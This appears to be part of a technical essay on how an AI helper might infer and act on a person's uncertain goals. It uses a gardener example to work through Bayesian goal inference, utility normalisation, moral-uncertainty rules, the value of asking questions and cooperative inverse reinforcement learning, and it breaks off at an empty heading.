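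Other assumptions about mistakes give different weights, even with the same behaviour and prior. If the chance is proportional to 1/r², which makes bad policies rarer, the weights become 0.57 for food, 0.29 for beauty and 0.14 for wildlife. If it is proportional to 1/√r, they become 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23, so beauty overtakes food.

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 research training programme that adapts Kosoy's ideas, also weights each candidate, multiplying a simplicity prior by a function of the fit, which it describes as "a kind of" likelihood. According to a footnote, this assumes that the likelihood rises exponentially with how well the person serves the goal, whereas a realistic likelihood would rise quickly and then fall, because people are intelligent but not perfect. The proposal also says that simplicity and fit probably should not count equally, and suggests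 finding the right balance by testing the method on simple artificial agents. But a balance that works for those agents will work for people only if people make similar mistakes.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) supplies both a prior and a likelihood. Its aim is to tell whether an object is an agent pursuing a goal or a device that only reacts to its surroundings. The test world is a grid with four balloons, each a possible goal with the same prior probability. At each step, an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

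Under their formula, a candidate's probability can change while its fit stays the same. Suppose a gardener makes ten decisions, each among four actions, of which one is best for food and one is best for beauty (sometimes the same one). The gardener takes the best action for food seven times and the best for beauty six times. If these are the only two possible goals and they start out equally likely, the probability that the goal is food is 0.84. If the gardener keeps up the same rates, that probability rises to 0.97 after 20 decisions and 0.999 after 40, while the fits stay at 70 per cent for food and 60 per cent for beauty.

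The near-certainty depends on assuming that the gardener has exactly one of the two goals. A gardener who wanted both could produce the same record, and the calculation would still give a 99.9 per cent probability that the goal was food alone.

An experiment by Orseau and colleagues shows how much this kind of assumption matters. An object headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. When the model assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the path looked so inefficient that the object seemed more like a device than an agent. When the model allowed an agent to change its goal occasionally, the odds strongly favoured an agent. Ordinary inefficiency had less effect. Another object took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by merely reacting to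 the surroundings.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, uses Bayes' theorem to infer the utility function of any physical structure in a cellular automaton, a simulated world of cells that change according to fixed rules. His prior favours simple utility functions. His likelihood is the probability that an approximately rational agent with a given utility function would choose that structure. These probabilities must add up to one over all possible structures, so a goal that almost every structure serves, such as increasing disorder, gives little probability to any one of them. This has much the same effect as Kosoy's count of rival policies. Oesterheld's scheme is far more general than the balloon model, but he leaves the likelihood partly unspecified because philosophers still disagree about what a rational choice is. He regards the prior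 as ultimately subjective, and notes that the likelihood depends on what exactly it means for a structure to have a certain goal.

The likelihood is also where the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann comes in. They write the likelihood of a policy π, given a reward function R, as a sum over planners p:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The weight on a candidate utility function is undefined until someone supplies P(p), a prior over how people plan and make mistakes. Evidence can correct a poor prior when the rival explanations predict different behaviour. But if two pairs of planner and reward predict the same behaviour, the odds between them stay where the prior put them, so a probability can stay at 0.4 forever if the helper learns only from behaviour.

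### When no fact settles the goal

There may also be no fact about whether the gardener's real goal is food or beauty. This would be *indeterminacy*, which differs from ignorance. Counting hairs can't settle whether a man with thinning hair is bald, because "bald" has no exact boundary, and "the gardener's goal" may be similarly vague. The weights would then reflect only the gardener's behaviour and the conventions used to calculate the weights. Some candidate goals, such as wanting the garden barren, could still be clearly wrong.

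Oesterheld takes a view like this of all physical objects. In a purely physical world, he writes, a structure's "true intentions" do not really exist, because there is only the structure itself. He therefore interprets the probabilities as being about what someone who chose the structure would have been trying to achieve. He weights the utility functions by these probabilities and uses their sum as the structure's welfare. An observer uncertain about a hidden goal would do the same calculation, but Oesterheld says there is no actual utility for the sum to estimate.

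In a footnote, Oesterheld considers letting a structure have several utility functions at once, as a patient can have several diseases. A doctor can be 90 per cent sure that a patient has flu and 80 per cent sure that the same patient has a sprained ankle, so the probabilities don't have to add up to one. For simplicity, Oesterheld assumes instead that each structure has exactly one utility function. A helper that treats its weights as probabilities adding up to one makes the same assumption. If it allowed several goals, it could put a probability of 1 on the gardener wanting each of food, beauty and wildlife, and still not know how much each matters to the gardener relative to the others.

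It is harder to show that a goal is indeterminate than that it is unknown. If the weights stop changing, the helper may only have run out of useful evidence. The goal is indeterminate only if several candidates would remain equally good even after the helper knew everything about the person, including how their brain works and what they would say after reflection. Kosoy suspects that any ambiguity left at finite g can be resolved arbitrarily, or perhaps by a cautious rule. An arbitrary choice overlooks no fact about the person if the goal is indeterminate, but it could easily be wrong if the goal is merely unknown.

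### Two gardeners with the same garden

Suppose two gardeners, Ruth and Tom, have the same habits of digging, sowing, watering and mowing. Ruth wants only food but is clumsy. Her border is bright because she mixed up the seed packets, and her hedge is full of birds because she forgets to trim it. Tom wants food, beauty and wildlife, and is so skilled that his policy is the best of the 1,024 for his mixture of the three. An observer who sees only their gardening gives both weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

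If the weights are probabilities, they make sense for Ruth, and someone who discovered how clumsy she is could raise the probability of food towards 1. For Tom, all three candidates are wrong if each is supposed to be his only goal. As the helper learns more about him, probability should move from all three to a fourth candidate, the mixture.

The observer's list may not include that candidate. Tom's policy is the best of 1,024 for the mixture, which gives the mixture 10 bits of success. But describing the mixture takes 8 bits for the three goals and perhaps 2 more for their proportions, so it scores zero and drops off the list. This happens partly because the example is small. When policies are hundreds of bits long, the extra bits of success could easily outnumber the extra bits of description. The observer would then attribute the mixture to both gardeners, and would be wrong about Ruth.

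As degrees of fit, the weights are correct for both gardeners, but the helper can't tell from them what either gardener wants. As shares of what each gardener wants, they are wrong for Ruth, who wants only food, and could be right for Tom only by luck. The same policy can be best for a range of mixtures, say from 30 to 55 per cent food. The weights come from counts of rival policies and lengths of descriptions, which don't measure how many beans Tom would give up for another pair of blackbirds.

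Whether the gardeners' goals are indeterminate depends on what counts as a fact about a goal. If thoughts and regrets count, each gardener has a definite goal. A poor bean harvest upsets Ruth, but she wouldn't notice if the birds left. If only gardening counts, Ruth and Tom don't differ in their goals, and "clumsy" and "torn" are two descriptions of the same thing. That is hard to believe, because vegetable beds would delight Ruth and leave Tom missing the birds. We could probably tell them apart from a broader record of behaviour, including what they say. If Ruth were so mistaken about herself that she answered every question as Tom would, only the workings of her mind would distinguish her from him. Kosoy's proposal might be able to use that difference, because its notion of a policy may include some private thinking.

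### Counting the same goal twice

The weights can also change when the observer describes the same goals in more detail. Suppose the observer replaces "beauty" with two nearly identical candidates, "a beautiful garden with mostly warm colours" and "a beautiful garden with mostly cool colours", which fit the gardener's behaviour equally well. If each gets the weight that beauty had, the four candidates are weighted 16:16:16:8. The two versions of beauty together now have 57 per cent of the weight, up from 40, and food has fallen from 40 per cent to 29, even though the observer has learned nothing new about the gardener.

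Splitting beauty into two versions isn't a problem for degrees of fit until someone adds the degrees up, because a policy can fit both versions as well as it fitted the original. The split matters if the weights are probabilities or shares. Neither the probability that the gardener wants some kind of beauty nor how much the gardener cares about it should depend on how many kinds the observer lists.

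*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a similar example about ravens. Someone who considers every proportion of black ravens equally likely expects half of all ravens to be black. If they also distinguish white ravens from coloured ones, and consider every three-way division equally likely, they expect only a third to be black. A prior based on description length can prevent this. In the garden example, the observer needs one more bit to say which version of beauty is meant, so each version takes 3 bits instead of 2. Each gets half the original weight, and the two together still have 40 per cent.

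*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* proves a general version of this result. If a short program can sort detailed hypotheses into broader groups, the prior weights of the hypotheses in a group add up to the weight of the group's description, up to a constant factor. The observer must therefore write every description in the same programming language and give candidates with longer descriptions less weight, counting the full length of each. The result does not cover a hand-written list of candidates with equal weights.

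Even with the right prior, the theorem's guarantee holds only up to a constant factor. The paper treats an additive constant of 100 as reasonable, and adding 100 bits to a description changes its weight by a factor of 2^100. So the theorem keeps the weight of beauty bounded however finely the observer divides beauty, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of that weight in a list of three candidates.

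Splitting a goal into several candidates can also cause a helper to ignore it. If the observer divides beauty into eight versions, each needs 3 more bits to describe, so it scores 1 instead of 4. A helper that drops every candidate scoring below 2 would drop all eight, although together they have as much weight as food. The helper should therefore group similar candidates before dropping any.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an AI system learns a reward function from people's judgements of alternative answers. It shows that adding near-copies of an answer can significantly change the learned reward function. The duplicates are answers rather than goals, but in both cases the result depends on how many similar items happen to be on the list. The paper notes that the change can be worthwhile if the original data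 were unrepresentative. Similarly, an observer may have good reason to give beauty more weight, but having two names for it is not a reason to do so.

### How moral uncertainty differs

Philosophers have developed several rules for acting under *moral uncertainty*, when a person doesn't know which moral theory is true. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, for example, averages the theories' verdicts, while in a moral parliament imagined delegates for each theory bargain and vote. These rules were designed for uncertainty about morality, which is a different situation from a helper's uncertainty about a person's goals, even though each theory could be replaced with a candidate goal.

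In moral uncertainty, the weights are *credences*, or degrees of belief. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 that animals' interests matter morally and 0.4 that they don't. A helper's weights are credences only if it treats them as probabilities and has a defensible prior and likelihood. Fit scores are not degrees of belief. The usual treatment of moral uncertainty also assumes that at most one of the theories is true. That assumption would suit Ruth's possible goals, but it would suit Tom's only if the list included his mixture.

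A person unsure which moral theory is true and a helper unsure about someone's goal both decide using their own credences, but the helper's credences concern another person, who may not be uncertain at all. Ruth, for example, knows that she wants food. In Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's (2025) setup for AI assistance, only the human knows their utility function or functions, and the assistant has to learn them. Someone unsure about moral theories usually can't ask anyone who knows the answer, and a helper couldn't either if the gardener's goal were indeterminate.

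Moral theories may not share units. One theory might measure happiness and another the seriousness of broken promises, with no agreed way to convert between them. Some theories may not assign numbers at all. A helper doesn't face that last problem, because its candidates are utility functions, which assign numbers by definition. But their units still don't match. Oesterheld points out that doubling a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but makes it count for more in a sum.

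Tom might be able to supply a common scale by saying how much food he would give up for more wildlife. Ruth can't, because she wants only food. A helper unsure of her goal would have to compare how much a good harvest matters if she wants food with how much a bright border would matter if she wanted beauty, and Ruth makes no trade-offs that show how the two compare.

Some people are themselves morally uncertain. Suppose a third gardener, Nadia, would grow only food if she were sure that animals didn't matter. She has a credence of 0.6 that they do, so she keeps the hedge for the birds. A helper might understand her perfectly and know that she wants to do what is right, but neither of them would know what that is. Watching her longer wouldn't tell them. The 0.6 is Nadia's own credence, and moral arguments could change it.

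Nadia's behavior may look like Tom's, but she might settle on one answer after reflection, while Tom would still want several things. If the helper treated 0.6 as wildlife's fixed share of what she wants, it would keep compromising after she had stopped wanting a compromise. *PreDCA* describes an AI that serves the utility function its user had before the AI started running. For Nadia, it matters whether that function includes a desire to do what is right or only the compromise she had reached by then.

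## Maximising the weighted average

The most obvious way to act on several candidates is to average them. For each plan, the helper multiplies the plan's utility under each candidate by that candidate's weight and adds up the results, then picks the plan with the highest total. Vegetable beds get

0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 45 + 0.2 × 0 = 58.

The mixed plot gets 24 + 20 + 11 = 55, the meadow gets 0 + 28 + 20 = 48, and the unchanged garden gets 30, so the helper plants vegetable beds. If the weights are probabilities, these totals are expected utilities, and the helper treats uncertainty about the gardener's goal the same way as uncertainty about the weather.

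### Why averaging adds no caution

If nothing the helper learns will ever change the weights, it might as well be certain of the goal. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be the candidates, w₁, w₂ and w₃ their weights, and E_π[U] the expected utility of policy π when the goal is U. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

w₁E_π[U₁] + w₂E_π[U₂] + w₃E_π[U₃] = E_π[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃].

The helper maximises the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the expected value of a single utility function, the weighted sum of the three. So if the helper can't tell which of three goals the gardener has, it behaves exactly as it would if it were certain the gardener wanted all three in those proportions, and Ruth and Tom would get the same garden given the same weights.

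So uncertainty about the goal doesn't make the helper more careful. If the gardener wants wildlife, vegetable beds score 0, which is worse than doing nothing, but the helper plants them anyway because their average is three points higher. Stronger disagreement wouldn't change the plan either. If the helper split its 0.2 weight on wildlife equally between a gardener who cares twice as much about birds and one who doesn't care about anything, the averages would stay the same. Any caution has to come from a different rule or from the utility functions themselves, for example because the gardener dislikes risk.

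A helper that can learn is in a slightly different position, because its weights will depend on what it observes. Kosoy covers this case in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, which concerns agents that never directly perceive what they are trying to achieve, such as a donor who never meets the person the donation saves. One can replace the true reward with its expected value given everything the agent has observed so far. Every policy then has the same expected utility as before, so the agent still maximises one function, although that function now depends on the evidence as well as on the outcome. (This is how asking the gardener a question can be worthwhile.)

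Averaging does change the agent's *regret*, how far it falls short of a reference agent that knew the truth from the start. A helper that knew the goal would plant vegetable beds for food and a meadow for beauty or wildlife, and would average 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 88. A helper that plants vegetable beds regardless averages 58, so its regret is 30. If we replace the three candidates with their average, the reference helper knows only the average goal and also plants vegetable beds. The measured regret is then zero, even though the helper still loses an average of 30 points by not knowing the true goal.

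Kosoy gives an example in which this ignorance is permanent, because two hypotheses call for opposite actions and no observation could distinguish them. She avoids such cases by considering only rewards that some experiment could estimate. For the gardener, this would mean assuming the helper can do something to find out the goal.

### How the scales decide the plan

The vegetable beds won only because of the arbitrary scales used for the three candidates. If we double every number in the wildlife column, the new numbers represent the same goal. But the vegetable beds still get 58, while the mixed plot now gets 24 + 20 + 22 = 66 and the meadow gets 0 + 28 + 40 = 68, so the helper plants a meadow instead.

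If we multiply the wildlife column by k, the beds score 58, the mixed plot scores 44 + 11k, and the meadow scores 28 + 20k. The beds win when k is below about 1.27, the meadow wins when it is above about 1.78, and the mixed plot wins in between. The unchanged garden never wins, because the mixed plot beats it under every candidate.

Watching the gardener for longer won't determine k. Behaviour can reveal the relative sizes of the numbers within a column, but a gardener with a single goal, like Ruth, makes no trade-offs that would show how one column compares with another. The zero points don't matter, because adding ten to a whole column raises every plan's total by the same amount.

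### The two-envelopes problem

The difficulty remains even if the helper knows that the gardener values both beans and blackbirds. Suppose the helper thinks a nesting pair of blackbirds is equally likely to be worth two kilograms of beans or half a kilogram. Measured in beans, a pair is worth 1.25 kilograms on average, so the helper should give up a kilogram to gain a pair. Measured in blackbirds, a kilogram is worth either half a pair or two pairs, which also averages 1.25, so the helper should give up a pair to gain a kilogram. The two calculations use the same hypotheses and odds, and differ only in the choice of unit.

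Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which similar reasoning seems to show that someone holding one of two sealed envelopes of money should always swap it for the other. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik discusses a version with two elephants and a human, and argues that it can be solved only when the uncertainty is factual. If the goal is to maximise one known quantity, such as a certain kind of brain activity, everything can be measured in units of that quantity. If the human has 1 unit and the two elephants together are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2, the elephants average 1.25 units, and there is no reason to switch back to the human.

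But if we are uncertain which of two utility functions to use, we can multiply either by any number. In Tomasik's example, the weighted average favours the elephants by 1.25 to 1. Multiplying one of the functions by 1,000 makes it favour the human by 500.5 to 251. He concludes that no multiplier is the right one.

The choice of unit can greatly change the weighted average. Scott Garrabrant gave an example in his answer to Chris_Leong's (2019) question, *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* He imagined giving equal odds to the view that a human life is worth as much as a chicken's and the view that it is worth a million times as much. On average, humans come out about twice as valuable as chickens if a human is worth 1 unit under both views, but about 500,000 times as valuable if a chicken is worth 1 unit under both.

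### Rules for setting the scales

Several researchers have looked for a general rule that sets the scales without favouring any candidate. Range normalisation rescales each candidate so that its worst plan scores 0 and its best scores 1. Variance normalisation gives every candidate the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its utilities from their mean. Under either rule, the meadow has the highest weighted average of the four plans.

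| Scales | Vegetable beds | Mixed plot | Unchanged | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 58 | 55 | 30 | 48 |
| Wildlife doubled | 58 | 66 | 36 | 68 |
| Equal range | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Equal variance | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.80 | 0.37 |

For range normalisation, we divide the food and wildlife columns by 100. Beauty runs only from 30 to 70, so we subtract 30 and divide by 40, which gives the beds 0.375 and the meadow 1. The beds then total 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.55, and the meadow totals 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60. For variance normalisation, we subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The standard deviations are 37.0 for food, 14.3 for beauty and 36.6 for wildlife. Both rules make beauty count about two and a half times as much as before, relative to the other goals.

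That may be a mistake, because these four plans may really differ little in beauty, in which case a gardener who wanted beauty would have little at stake. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, make this objection to any method that uses only the available options. They also prove that such methods can produce cycles, recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A. They prefer to normalise over all the choices a person might face, weighted by how likely each seemed before any evidence came in. A helper would then need to know how a meadow compares with every garden it might ever be able to plant. They admit that this is hard to use, but say they aim to define the correct choice, not to give a practical procedure.

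Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors judge the methods by a principle of equal say, on which equally credible moral theories should have equal influence. They reject range normalisation because of cases like Sophie's. She is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that forbids all lies and treats other acts as roughly equal. After range normalisation, a lie under the second theory is as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Variance normalisation reduces the influence of the theory that forbids lies, and they tentatively prefer it.

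However, giving each candidate goal an equal say is a questionable aim for a helper. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors acknowledge the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. One can't be unfair to a candidate goal either. If Ruth wants only food, nobody loses out when the wildlife goal has too little influence.

Adding a useless option can also change the decision under both rules. Suppose someone suggests covering the garden with gravel, which scores 0 for food, −30 for beauty and 0 for wildlife. No candidate ranks gravel above any other plan. But it widens the range of beauty scores to 100, the same as for food and wildlife, so range normalisation now restores the original scales. The beds total 0.70, the mixed plot 0.67 and the meadow 0.60, so the helper now plants vegetable beds.

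In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong compared several methods and found none clearly superior. All of them can fail as in the gravel example. Range normalisation, which he called the dumbest method, did best on the other properties he checked. Unlike variance normalisation, it isn't affected by listing the same option twice. If a helper using variance normalisation counts "do nothing" as seven options, one for each day of the week, and gives all ten options equal weight, its choice changes from the meadow to the vegetable beds. Weighting options by their prior probability prevents this if the seven together get the weight of a single "do nothing" option.

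In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong proposed a method that ignores options no candidate would choose. It starts with a "random dictator" policy, which picks a candidate at random according to the weights and follows that candidate's best plan. In the garden, this means vegetable beds with probability 0.4 and the meadow with probability 0.6. Each candidate's unit is the amount by which its best plan beats this lottery, which is 60 points for food, 10 for beauty and 40 for wildlife. Dividing by these units gives weighted averages of 3.3 for the meadow, 2.7 for the mixed plot and 2.5 for the beds.

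Gravel no longer matters, but the method counts agreement twice. Beauty and wildlife both favour the meadow, so the lottery usually picks it. That makes the units for beauty and wildlife small, so their utilities count for more, and the helper then multiplies them by their weights as well. Armstrong pointed out this double counting himself, but wasn't sure how serious it was.

### Expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism

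Moral philosophers call the averaging rule "maximising expected choiceworthiness". An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a moral theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule for theories that share a common scale. They argue mainly that a sensible choice should depend on how much is at stake as well as on which theory is most likely. In one of their cases, Susan is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third option seems the sensible choice, although neither view recommends it. Similarly, the mixed plot isn't the best plan under any candidate.

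MacAskill and his co-authors also propose treating every multiple of a theory as a theory in its own right, so the question of scale becomes a question of how much credence each multiple deserves. A helper would then have one candidate that values wildlife and another that values it twice as much. But the helper couldn't learn from the gardener's behaviour how to divide its credence between the two.

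The rule's main difficulty is *fanaticism*, in which a very unlikely theory determines the decision because the stakes are huge according to that theory. In one example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, which favours the lie by 9.99 units, and gives 1 per cent credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Since 1 per cent of infinity is still infinite, the rule forbids the lie. But Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which *not* saving the lives is infinitely wrong, so refusing to lie also has an expected value of minus infinity. Any option could also be infinitely wrong on one theory and infinitely right on another. If Doug gives both theories some credence, the option's expected value is undefined, and the rule can't recommend anything.

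MacAskill and his co-authors reply that infinite stakes cause the same trouble in ordinary decisions under uncertainty, so a solution there should also work here. They don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory one. They also suggest that theories with absolute prohibitions may only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another.

Large finite scores can cause the same problem. Suppose the helper adds a candidate with a weight of 0.001, under which digging up the garden's old hedge for vegetables loses 100,000 points. That lowers the plan's weighted average by 100 points, so a one-in-a-thousand possibility determines the choice. Range normalisation would prevent this, because a candidate with a weight of 0.001 could then shift the gap between two plans by at most 0.001. As Sophie's case shows, though, even this capped influence can be too much when the options score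 almost equally under the other candidates.

### Backing a single candidate

A helper could avoid the problem of scales by acting on only one candidate. In *In defence of my favourite theory*, Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) defended this approach to moral uncertainty, in which a person follows the theory they find most credible. In the garden, food and beauty tie at 0.4. For ties, Gustafsson and Torpman add a condition that in effect requires people to stick with the theory they have been following, so a helper that planted vegetable beds one spring wouldn't dig them up for a meadow the next.

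Kosoy's suggestion that the remaining ambiguity could be resolved arbitrarily is a looser version of this idea, because the helper needn't even pick the candidate with the most weight. She was thinking of agents with enough agency that their candidates nearly agree, so an arbitrary choice would do little harm. For the more skilled gardener, with 96 per cent of the weight on food, a random choice in proportion to the weights would nearly always pick food. For the first gardener, it would lead to vegetable beds 40 per cent of the time and the meadow 60 per cent, for an average of 52 on the original scales, which is below both the vegetable beds (58) and the mixed plot (55). The random choice could also lose 100 points by planting a meadow for someone who wants food.

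If the goal is indeterminate, averaging can be arbitrary too, because no fact determines how one candidate's units compare with another's. In this example, the helper can make any of the three new plans win by choosing a suitable scale for wildlife. Unlike an arbitrary choice of one goal, though, averaging allows the mixed plot to win.

The usual objection to following a favourite theory is that the favourite depends on how finely we divide the theories. If the helper splits food into beans and potatoes, with 0.2 each, beauty becomes the favourite and the helper plants a meadow. Gustafsson and Torpman answer that we should treat two theories as one only if they will certainly never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that this leaves the favourite with very little probability. Someone might give 2 per cent to utilitarianism and 1 per cent to each of 98 versions of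 a rival view, and would have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 opposed it.

A different argument persuaded Gustafsson to give up the approach. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) shows that the approach can lead to a plan that is worse according to every theory the person takes seriously. In the garden example, suppose the helper gives food and wildlife 0.5 each, and expects news that will raise one of them to 0.6. Whichever goal the news favours, the helper will then choose between a specialised garden, worth 5 for that goal and 1 for the other, and a compromise worth 4 for both. A helper that follows its favourite always picks the specialised garden. If the goal is really food, the news will favour food with probability 0.6, so the expected value of this policy is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the compromise would give 4. The calculation for wildlife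 is the same.

Gustafsson shows that range and variance normalisation fail in the same way, because they also follow the more probable theory when there are only two options. Normalising over the whole sequence of choices avoids the failure, but it lets options the person can no longer reach affect what they should do now. He argues that no rule can avoid both problems without comparing values across theories. If the helper had a common scale, it could calculate that the specialised garden was worth only 3.4 on average, and would choose the compromise.

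### Agents trained under moral uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried several of these ideas on artificial agents. They note that averaging is easy to implement when the theories share a scale, because ordinary reinforcement learning can use the weighted sum as its reward. Their experiments used two theories that don't share a scale, a utilitarianism that counts all harm and a deontological theory that counts only harm the agent causes. The agents acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Ecoffet and Lehman set the credences, and the agents didn't revise them.

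In one method, Nash voting, each theory had its own learning program and a limited number of votes. The agent weighted the votes by its credence in each theory and took the action with the highest total. In the basic trolley problem, the agent always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track, because both programs used all their votes. When the same votes had to cover two trolley problems in a row, the programs learned to save some for when more was at stake.

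Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, variance voting, scales each theory's preferences to the same average variance, then adds them up, weighted by credence. Its choices depended on the number of people at risk, and it could also select a compromise option. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent could let the trolley hit many people, divert it towards two, or push a large man in front of it. Variance voting often diverted the trolley when the credences were similar, while Nash voting almost never did, because diverting it wasn't either theory's first choice.

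Variance voting failed when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that was never the best option under either theory. Doomsday scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory. Equalising the variances shrank the other utilitarian preferences much more than the deontological ones, and in many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley. The gravel in the garden has the same kind of effect.

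Ecoffet and Lehman left more realistic environments to future work. Gustafsson later argued that variance voting has a further problem. Averaging the variance over all the situations an agent encounters may avoid the plans that every theory considers worse, but then situations that are no longer possible can influence the agent's choices. Other work bases moral decisions in reinforcement learning on different foundations. For example, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses the reasons for and against an action.

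### Comparing goals within one person

A person's possible goals may be easier to compare than moral theories. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* gives the example of someone unsure whether enjoying poetry is better for people than enjoying a bath. Both views use the same notion of value and differ only on how much each pleasure contributes to a person's good. MacAskill and his co-authors describe Rebecca, who is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or self-realisation. She can choose a life devoted to either, or a third life with very nearly as much of both. The third life is clearly the sensible choice, so some comparison between the two values must be possible, although another philosopher had listed them as obviously impossible to compare. The goals in the garden example are harder to compare, because the mixed plot gives up a lot of both food and wildlife.

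Another option is to fix the scale with something that matters equally whichever goal is right. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes using what we experience directly. An hour of digging, for example, probably tires the gardener just as much whether it is for beans or for birds. In the discussion under *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a commenter suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory, but then found a flaw. If each extra dollar is worth less than the last under some theory, cutting that theory's budget makes its next dollar worth more. Keeping the dollar's value fixed then means giving the theory less influence, so its budget shrinks again, eventually to nothing. The commenter still thought the method sensible for learning a person's values, though not for moral uncertainty.

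The gardener's behaviour might still help us compare the two candidates' scales. Suppose the gardener works ten hours a week, and the tenth hour adds two points under the food candidate or one point under the wildlife candidate. If the gardener stops when another hour is no longer worth the effort, two food points are worth the same as one wildlife point. Doubling the wildlife column to match gives the meadow the highest weighted average. But this calculation assumes that the gardener judges well when to stop, and someone who mixes up seed packets may misjudge that too. It also uses the value of one more hour at the current level of effort, while the helper's plans would transform the whole garden.

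## Asking before acting

A helper that averages its candidate utility functions with fixed weights is no more cautious than one that is sure of the goal. If it can learn more before it commits, it can choose a different plan for each thing it might learn. That gives it a reason to keep its options open and to ask.

### What a question is worth

A helper that knew the gardener's goal would average 88 points, as calculated in the previous section, while the best plan without that knowledge averages 58. A reliable answer to "What do you want from the garden?" is therefore worth 30 points, and the helper should ask when the gardener's lost time and annoyance amount to less than that.

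Suppose instead that the gardener names the right goal 70 per cent of the time and each wrong goal 15 per cent of the time. The helper's best response is to plant vegetable beds if the answer is "food" and a meadow otherwise. If the goal really is food, this scores 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average. If it is beauty, it scores 0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 45 = 66.25, and if it is wildlife, 0.85 × 100 = 85. Overall, asking yields

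0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 66.25 + 0.2 × 85 = 71.5.

Even this unreliable answer is worth 13.5 points. When asking carries no penalty, it can't lower the expected result, because the helper can always ignore the answer. Asking is worthless only if no answer would change the plan. Here, that happens only if the gardener names the right goal less than about 39 per cent of the time, a threshold slightly above the accuracy of random guessing.

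Obeying the gardener is riskier than asking, because the gardener may name the wrong goal. The gardener would have to be right more than about 45 per cent of the time for a helper that always followed the best planting plan for the named goal to do better than one that never asked.

Waiting for an answer can also be worthwhile. Suppose any new planting is permanent and the gardener can't give a reliable answer until next year. Over two seasons, planting vegetable beds now yields 58 + 58 = 116, while leaving the garden unchanged for a season and then planting the right thing yields 30 + 88 = 118. With the 70 per cent answer, waiting is better only if the garden will last at least four seasons. If the helper could easily dig up whatever it planted, it would have no reason to wait.

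### A game with a shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning a person's reward function as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function, but both players know the initial probability of each possible function, and each sees what the other does. The robot aims to serve the human, so if it learns that the human wants coffee, it makes coffee for the human but doesn't come to want coffee itself.

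Since the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

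In simulations of a robot learning to navigate, demonstrations designed to teach gave better results than demonstrations that earned the most reward. The robot did best when it expected a moderately noisy teacher. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best route.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a single-agent planning problem, in which the robot needs to track only the current situation and its beliefs about the reward. Once the robot has no more chances to learn, it should maximise the average reward function, as in the previous section.

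The model assumes that the human knows the reward function and that the function never changes. For the best results, it also assumes that the human and robot agree in advance on what their actions will mean. This last assumption matters a great deal because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes, what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy. A gardener who plants a single row of beans might be hinting that the robot should plant more, or might want only that row. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied people who use their actions purely as signals. This can work as well as any method, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets the signals using a different code from the human's.

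### The off-switch game

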